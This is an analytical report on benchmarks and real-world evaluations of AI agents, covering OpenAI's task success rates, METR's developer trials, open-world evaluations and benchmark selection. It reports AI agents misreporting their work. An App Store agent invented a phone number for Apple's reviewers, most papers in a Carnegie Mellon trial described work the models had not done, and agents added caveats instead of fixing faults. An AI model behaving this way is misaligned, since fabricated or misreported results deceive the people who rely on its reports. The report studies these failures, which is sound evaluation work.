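The agents did worst on some programming tasks, even though benchmark scores have risen most in programming. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a large existing system, and a mistake may show up only under heavy load.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, explains how the company estimated success. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, without timing anyone. The November report used an updated method, so the two sets of figures may not match exactly.

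Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures, and another 50 as uncertain. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If 30% of the requests were for monitoring and 70% for serving code, the success rates in the table would average 41%. Reversing those shares would raise the average to 63% without any improvement in the agents. But the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. If tasks also became harder within each time band, the figures would understate the agents' progress.

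OpenAI has unusual access, but also a reason to show rapid progress. It sells coding agents, announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the classifier's results. But a 25% success rate on serving code does little to promote OpenAI's products, and the company says that people remain central to its research.

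OpenAI's researchers are also far from typical customers. In October the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and staff can use unreleased models. An ordinary firm with a smaller budget and less experience would probably get less from its agents.

### Naam's case against extrapolated time horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work inside AI companies. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He thinks data like these show that popular forecasts are badly wrong.

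Naam compares these figures with forecasts that convert scores on Epoch's capability index into METR-style time horizons. The forecast horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the horizon more than 100-fold. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

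Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation. In the chart Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure rather than the extrapolated 33 times.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on how long different kinds of people take. METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the code, and in its side experiment such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that rate, sixteen minutes of a maintainer's work would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam acknowledges that the difference could be as much as tenfold. This could explain most of the gap, but only if OpenAI's estimates refer to people who already know its systems. The September report describes the estimates only as the time a human would take.

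METR and OpenAI also define success differently. A METR task comes with full instructions, and the model succeeds if its result passes. In OpenAI's November figures, an agent gets no credit if a researcher had to step in, even to answer one question. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate for tasks of that length was more than twice the unaided rate.

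This difference is especially important at an 80% threshold. Suppose one request in four, whatever the length of the task, leaves out something the agent can't find for itself. Even a perfect agent working without help would then succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests partly accounts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

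### Growth in OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's figures can be put through METR's formula to compare growth at the two thresholds. If the typical task lasts 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the geometric midpoints), the two success rates for each month determine a curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
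| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months in METR's November update, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The same data could therefore show both Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth. The 80% values are less reliable because they lie far below the shortest tasks in either band. Changes in delegation could have affected all four values.

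Naam's argument is stronger on the current level of capability. METR's latest 50% horizon is about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated here. That gap is a little over four doublings, which would take almost two years at a doubling time of five months. Success rates on real tasks are therefore a better guide than the METR chart for deciding what to delegate today. For a forecast, the rise from 23% to 46% matters as much as the low starting point.

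### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can measure how long people take to finish their work with and without AI, which avoids the need to judge whether an agent succeeded. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

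Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so its benchmark results gave little reason to expect that it would slow these developers down. But they knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant had less to contribute. The result doesn't show that AI slows down programmers who are less experienced or working on unfamiliar code.

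The mistaken estimates are a reason to be careful with surveys. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that they value the tool, but much weaker evidence of how much time it saves them.

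METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

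METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. It was also hard to time developers who had several agents working at once.

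Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the trial contains 20 tasks that AI speeds up and 60 that it doesn't, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If the developer withholds all 40, the measured saving is zero.

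METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't say by how much, and it decided to redesign the experiment. Selection bias will be hard to avoid in any trial that asks people to work without AI, since those who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

### From more code to more software

Faster individual tasks don't necessarily mean that a team finishes more products. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

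A simple formula shows how this could happen. If a share f of the time needed for a product goes on work that AI makes s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would be 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, releases would be only about 1.6 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to release it.

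The formula fits the two numbers, but other explanations do too. Some of the extra activity may be code that developers later replace, or small changes they wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. Releases also vary in size, so 30% more of them could contain more or less than 30% more software. The flat downloads suggest that users didn't want the additional software as much, though users may need time to discover it.

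OpenAI expects a similar bottleneck in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort. Computing power is another limit. Between May and October, its agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. The indexes use different benchmarks, and agents' work in October may improve only later models. But there is no evidence here that research output grew nearly as fast as the use of agents.

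Anthropic's experience looks more favourable. METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Some specialists had predicted much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that a good part of the speedup may reflect faster-growing spending and other resources, though they don't settle how much AI itself contributed.

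If METR is right, AI agents can substantially speed up research even though they often need help, because researchers can use the agents' successes and discard their failures. But METR measured that research output mainly through benchmark scores, so it is unclear how useful the resulting models are outside those benchmarks.

### Open-world evaluations

Some evaluators test an agent on one or a few large real-world jobs instead of a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (May 2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agent typically works with live services or real users, on a job that would take a person days or weeks. Because there are so few jobs, the evaluator can judge the results mainly by reading detailed logs, and may help when the agent meets an irrelevant obstacle. An evaluation can qualify without meeting all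 five criteria. For example, one that qualifies had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, in a sandbox rather than with live services.

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the program, the agent had to sign it digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. According to the logs, it also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

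The run cost about $1,000, but developing the app accounted for only $25. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark with a limit of $100 per task might have recorded a failure, even though the agent could do the work. One that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have counted the run as a success and missed the false phone number.

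Benchmarks can understate ability in several other ways. An agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often it can use a website, or a button that its software can't press reliably. A person can step in to clear such obstacles in one trial but not in hundreds. Budgets also limit what agents can show, since evaluators can't spend $20,000 on every task, which is about what the C compiler project cost. Finally, benchmarks usually report average performance, while a government preparing for new abilities may want to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions.

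Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train models on. A model may then improve at that kind of task without improving at messier versions of it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of always guessing on multiple-choice medical questions, which raises accuracy but would harm decisions about patients.

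A single success is weak evidence of reliability, though, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time may still succeed on its one attempt. Open-world evaluations are also poor at ranking models, because chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between the models. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and agents tested later may find an earlier solution online.

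A related method gave much less encouraging results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the main question of a study that isn't yet public. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power for each of two AI papers. The scientists who had done the original studies reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

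The reviewers found some of the agents' ideas impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and didn't fundamentally change course afterwards. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

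Two papers are too few to establish a general failure rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the logs show specific failures of judgement that wouldn't affect a score on most benchmarks, where the goal is fixed and a checker tests whether the agent has reached it.

### Context, reliability, review and adoption

Real tasks often depend on information that nobody has written down. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected, so an agent may need to know why a colleague made a decision last month. A benchmark normally supplies all the information the agent needs. When missing context is the problem, one answer from a colleague may be enough to solve it, and a company can raise its agents' success rate without changing the model by giving them access to its records.

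Unreliability is harder to work around. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will seldom finish a long project unaided. A person can stop mistakes from spreading by checking every step, but that means also spending time on the 80% that were correct.

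That review time can cancel out much of the gain. OpenAI's researchers said that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Some of them complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it in a larger experiment, according to Infobae. Work that passes tests still needs review, as METR found when maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. A higher score saves review time only if users can trust the work enough to check less.

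Many people who could benefit from agents aren't yet using them. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses it, but adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

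Slow adoption can keep AI's effect on the economy small even when the models can do the work. Better models may attract more users, but firms also have to buy the tools, train staff and reorganise jobs. Output could therefore keep rising for years after benchmark scores stop improving, as more firms learn to use existing models.

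## Which benchmarks should be used to track progress?

The right measure of progress depends on what you want to know and how soon you need to know it. Training loss shows improvement almost immediately, but developers can't tell from it what the finished model will do in an office. Firms' output may not reflect better models until years after they appear.

### Abstract and practical tests

Text prediction, puzzles and exams leave out most of the conditions of real work. Tests based on software and paid work include some of those conditions but lose other advantages.

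| Type of measure | Cost | Objectivity of grading | Models covered | Comparability over years | Closeness to real effects | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Low | Complete | Base models, usually tested only by their developer | Good while the text stays the same | Remote | None |
| Exams and puzzles | Mostly low | High, apart from errors in the key | Nearly all | Poor, because the tests saturate | Remote | Days |
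| Software tasks | Often thousands of dollars a run | Fairly high | Models that can use tools | Poor, because the tasks keep changing | Moderate | Days or weeks |
| Paid work | High | Moderate, because experts disagree | A few leading models | Fair so far | Close | Weeks or months |
| Usage and economic data | Varies | High for the counts, low for their cause | The whole market, seldom one model | Good | Direct | Months or years |

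Grading accounts for much of the difference in the time and money that benchmarks require. GPQA Diamond needs only an answer key and a short program. GDPval requires 1,980 comparisons per model, which at over an hour each take roughly a working year of expert time. Graders for the Remote Labor Index need only about 11 minutes per judgement, but three judgements on each of 240 projects add up to about 132 hours. Abstract tests can be expensive too. One run of the ARC-AGI-3 games cost almost $50,000.

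Practical tests cover fewer models because weak ones all score near zero. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Models work in simulated offices for up to eight hours per task. In one, they have to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. The best model passed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. When models all score zero, the test can't show which is better or whether this year's models have improved on last year's.

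Frequent changes to the tasks make it difficult to compare scores over time. In September, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week, and the scores of two models fell even though neither model had changed. According to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 before the revisions and 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second.

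### Loss, an index, trials or economic data

Jakub Pachocki wants to build on log-perplexity because it stays usable while other tests saturate and could serve as a shared limit for rival developers. In his essay for OpenAI, he expects it to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence. This may make it harder to interpret, because a flattening curve could mean either that progress had slowed or that it was continuing as fast as ever near the minimum.

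Epoch AI uses its capability index for the general trend and chooses other tests according to the question. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives these questions, in slightly different words:

1. Can AI do whole jobs? Epoch's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. One test it cites is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.
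2. Is AI improving in the areas likely to matter next to the economy? Epoch suggests watching cybersecurity, fast and reliable computer use, and whether a model can guide a less-skilled technician through the repair of a factory machine.
3. Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field?
4. Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? There may be one underlying ability, or developers may simply work on every field at once.
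5. Can AI do AI research? Realistic tests need a great deal of computing power, and outsiders see little of how the leading companies work.
6. Can a model learn while in use? In EBR-bench, models play the same long board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement with practice.
7. How much does extra thinking help? Experiments usually show logarithmic gains at best, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the spending again.
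8. Does reinforcement learning help with tasks unlike those in training? Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that developers probably didn't train them on.
9. Can AI produce new ideas? FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved mathematical problems that have a reasonable chance of needing one.

A single average would hide the answers to most of these questions. A model could gain ten index points by improving at mathematics and still learn nothing from its twentieth board game. The drawback of Epoch's approach is that some tests use only one café or one game, so a surprising result may be peculiar to that case.

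Defenders of open-ended trials want evaluators to spend more effort on them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes having AI attempt tasks that people do regularly, and repeating the exercise as models improve. This can reveal failures that a short graded task would miss. Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems, prepared by specialists from US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of research integrity, mostly because the models described work they hadn't done. More time didn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours.

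GPT-6 Astra's first place is doubtful because it was also the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The trial is much better evidence that these systems misreport their work than of which system is best.

Other people distrust the slope of any benchmark chart, because a one-point gain may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. They prefer to record when a model first does something specific, compare old and new outputs side by side, or track usage, investment and what customers will pay. A milestone, such as the first app that an agent gets into Apple's store, needs no scale. But a list of milestones shows little about the pace of progress between them, and economic data arrive late and reflect marketing, prices and training as well as model quality.

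Companies could shorten that delay by publishing data on how AI performs in their own work. Naam notes that OpenAI has released a monthly series and Google a chart for a single period, while Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Such data deserve more weight than an index as evidence of what agents can do at work today. Loss and indexes are more useful for early warning of new abilities, because a government that waited for economic data would learn of a dangerous ability only after people had begun to use it.

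### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Main measure | Check on it | Misreading to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI improving over the years? | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's time horizon, within one edition | Taking a point to be the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale |
| How far has AI automated AI research? | Success rate of agents on a company's own research tasks | Open-ended trials, and outside assessors with access to company data | Taking 46% of short tasks to mean 46% of research |
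| Is AI replacing paid work? | Remote Labor Index | Employment, output and adoption figures | Taking the share of projects automated to be the share of jobs lost |
| How far behind are the trailing models? | Months of delay on a capability index | A new or private test in a field that developers rarely train for | Comparing gaps in points from different scales |
| Which model suits my task? | A blind trial on one's own tasks and software | An independent index of similar work, with costs | Choosing the model at the top of a general ranking |

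The same two models can look far apart on one benchmark and fairly close on another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, scored 32. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has visitors vote on the same two models. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives their ratings for building web pages as 1,768 and 1,664. By the Elo formula, a 104-point lead means that voters should prefer Gemini's page about 65% of the time. Both results may be right, because a visitor judging a web page may not notice a weakness in physics or long office tasks.

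A gap between models is easier to interpret in months than in points, because it doesn't depend on what a point represents. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity scores about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. This comparison applies only to cybersecurity, though. Epoch AI notes that developers with less money may concentrate on a few popular fields, such as coding, and neglect others. The gap could therefore be longer in a field with no well-known benchmark.

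General rankings are a weak guide to which model to buy. In October, Gemini 4 Argon beat GPT-6 Astra by 68.9% to 63.1% on the index of work tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, while GPT-6 Astra was ahead on Epoch's index. The order can also change with the agent program the buyer uses. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that on ShellBench, which tests personal tasks such as managing a calendar and paying bills, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in Pi but lost when both ran in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with Pi and 38.1% with Claude Code.

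A buyer may not need the leading model. Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default. An index can also miss what makes a model pleasant to use. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort setting. But Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

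Under30CEO advises firms to try each vendor on five real tasks, using the same messy files they would give a new employee. Five tasks may expose an unsuitable product but can't settle a close choice. If one model succeeds on 80% of a firm's tasks and another on 60%, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one in about 36% of five-task trials. With thirty tasks, the chance falls to about 6%. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which model produced them.

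### A selection test

Someone choosing a benchmark for a chart, a purchase or a policy can apply the steps of the following test in order, and can usually stop if the benchmark fails an early one.

1. **What claim is the score meant to support?** "This model writes better Python" and "this model can replace a programmer" need different tests. Write the claim down before looking at the scores, or it will tend to drift towards whatever the benchmark happens to measure.
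2. **Is there room above the best score?** The relevant ceiling is the highest score a model can honestly reach, which on SWE-bench Pro may be only about 73%. A test on which every model scores zero is no better at separating them.
3. **Has someone audited the grading?** Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, one passed and three had flaws, while the other four gave too little information for a verdict. An unaudited test may still be sound, but these results are a poor reason to assume so.
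4. **Are there enough tasks?** The number needed depends on the difference one hopes to detect. Sixty-six tasks may reveal a gap of 15 points between two models, but a gap of three points takes about 25 times as many, or roughly 1,650, with the same number of attempts at each.
5. **Are the conditions fixed?** Every model needs the same version of the tasks and comparable limits on time and money. If the harness differs, the score belongs to the combination of model and harness.
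6. **Who ran it?** A developer can choose the setting that favours its model. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and publishes its code and many of its logs, but for others it relies on scores from outside leaderboards and can't vouch for them to the same degree.
7. **Is there a human baseline?** Ranking models doesn't require one. A claim that AI matches professionals does, and the people tested must be the kind of professionals in the claim.
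8. **What will replace it?** The makers should link the old and new versions before the test saturates, while the older models are still available.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the comparison itself and that the score counts partial credit. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Astra finishes more jobs.

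The two models' scores also covered different tasks. Astra's included all 122, while Fable's included 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, its average on all 122 could be from 46% to 54%, depending on how it would have done on the other nine. That uncertainty is about as large as Astra's lead. OpenAI also ran Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting and compared it with Fable at maximum effort, which probably made Fable look more expensive than a careful customer would find it. Astra may well be the better buy, but a fair comparison would use the same tasks and plot both models' scores at several levels of cost.

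### A panel for December 2026

No single benchmark passes the selection test for every question, so someone following AI progress in general needs several measures. Six are enough to cover pretraining, finished models, long tasks, AI research and paid work.

| Measure | Latest value | Source | When to read it | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Above 166 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead in October | Mantell and Stewart | Every three months | When fewer than four unsaturated tests support the leaders' values |
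| METR's time horizon, new tasks | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months (November) | Faisal | At each METR update | When METR can give only a lower limit for the best model |
| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | About 0.76 | OpenAI | Whenever OpenAI publishes a value | When OpenAI changes the text without rescoring older models |
| Unaided success on OpenAI's research tasks | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks (October) | TechRadar | Every three months | When both rates pass 90%, or the method changes without an overlap |
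| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | Center for AI Safety | Twice a year | When the best score passes 80%, or graders often disagree |
| Epoch's tests on its own work | Best average 65% of the rubric (October) | Hong and colleagues | Twice a year | When models meet the employee standard on most tasks |

The retirement points are rules of thumb. They are meant to make users decide in advance when to drop a measure, so that they don't drop it just because the results are unwelcome. ARC-AGI-3 is left out because the best model already scores 100%, and the Artificial Analysis index because changes to its scale would break the series. Both are still useful for other purposes.

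OpenAI supplies two of the six values. The overall success rate on its research tasks can change when researchers delegate different tasks, so the results are worth reading by type of work. TechRadar gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. A rise in all three would be better evidence of progress than a rise in the overall rate.

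When two measures disagree, the first explanations to consider are that one of them has changed its tasks, harness or grader since the last reading, or that the difference is due to chance. The 15.8% score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Suppose that next June the best model scores 19% there, while Epoch's index has risen by seven points, its usual gain in six months. The rise from 15.8% to 19% would be too small to show whether performance on paid work is following Epoch's index. Comparing the two models project by project would help, as would running Fable 5 again if the agents' software had changed.

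If the two measures still disagree after these checks, they are probably tracking different things, and averaging them would hide the difference. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster while Epoch's index kept its steady pace. This suggests that OpenAI's pretraining began improving faster, but that the abilities of finished models across the industry have not yet clearly done so. For anyone planning for next year, the faster fall in loss is a reason to check the index more often. If OpenAI's next two or three models don't depart from the index's trend either, there will be less reason to use loss as an early warning.

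By late November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index, but Hong found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. These results are compatible because the best available model can still be worse than an employee. When an employer is deciding whether to hire someone, the test on real work should count for more than the index, preferably using the employer's own tasks instead of Epoch's.

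Agreement between benchmarks also needs checking, because they may measure similar skills. Epoch AI's index has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, and five points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months, not far from the 3.6 months METR now reports. But Epoch AI notes that the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon were already highly correlated on the old tasks, and both lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence of general progress than either is alone. A matching rise on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge drawings, videos and sound, would add considerably more evidence.
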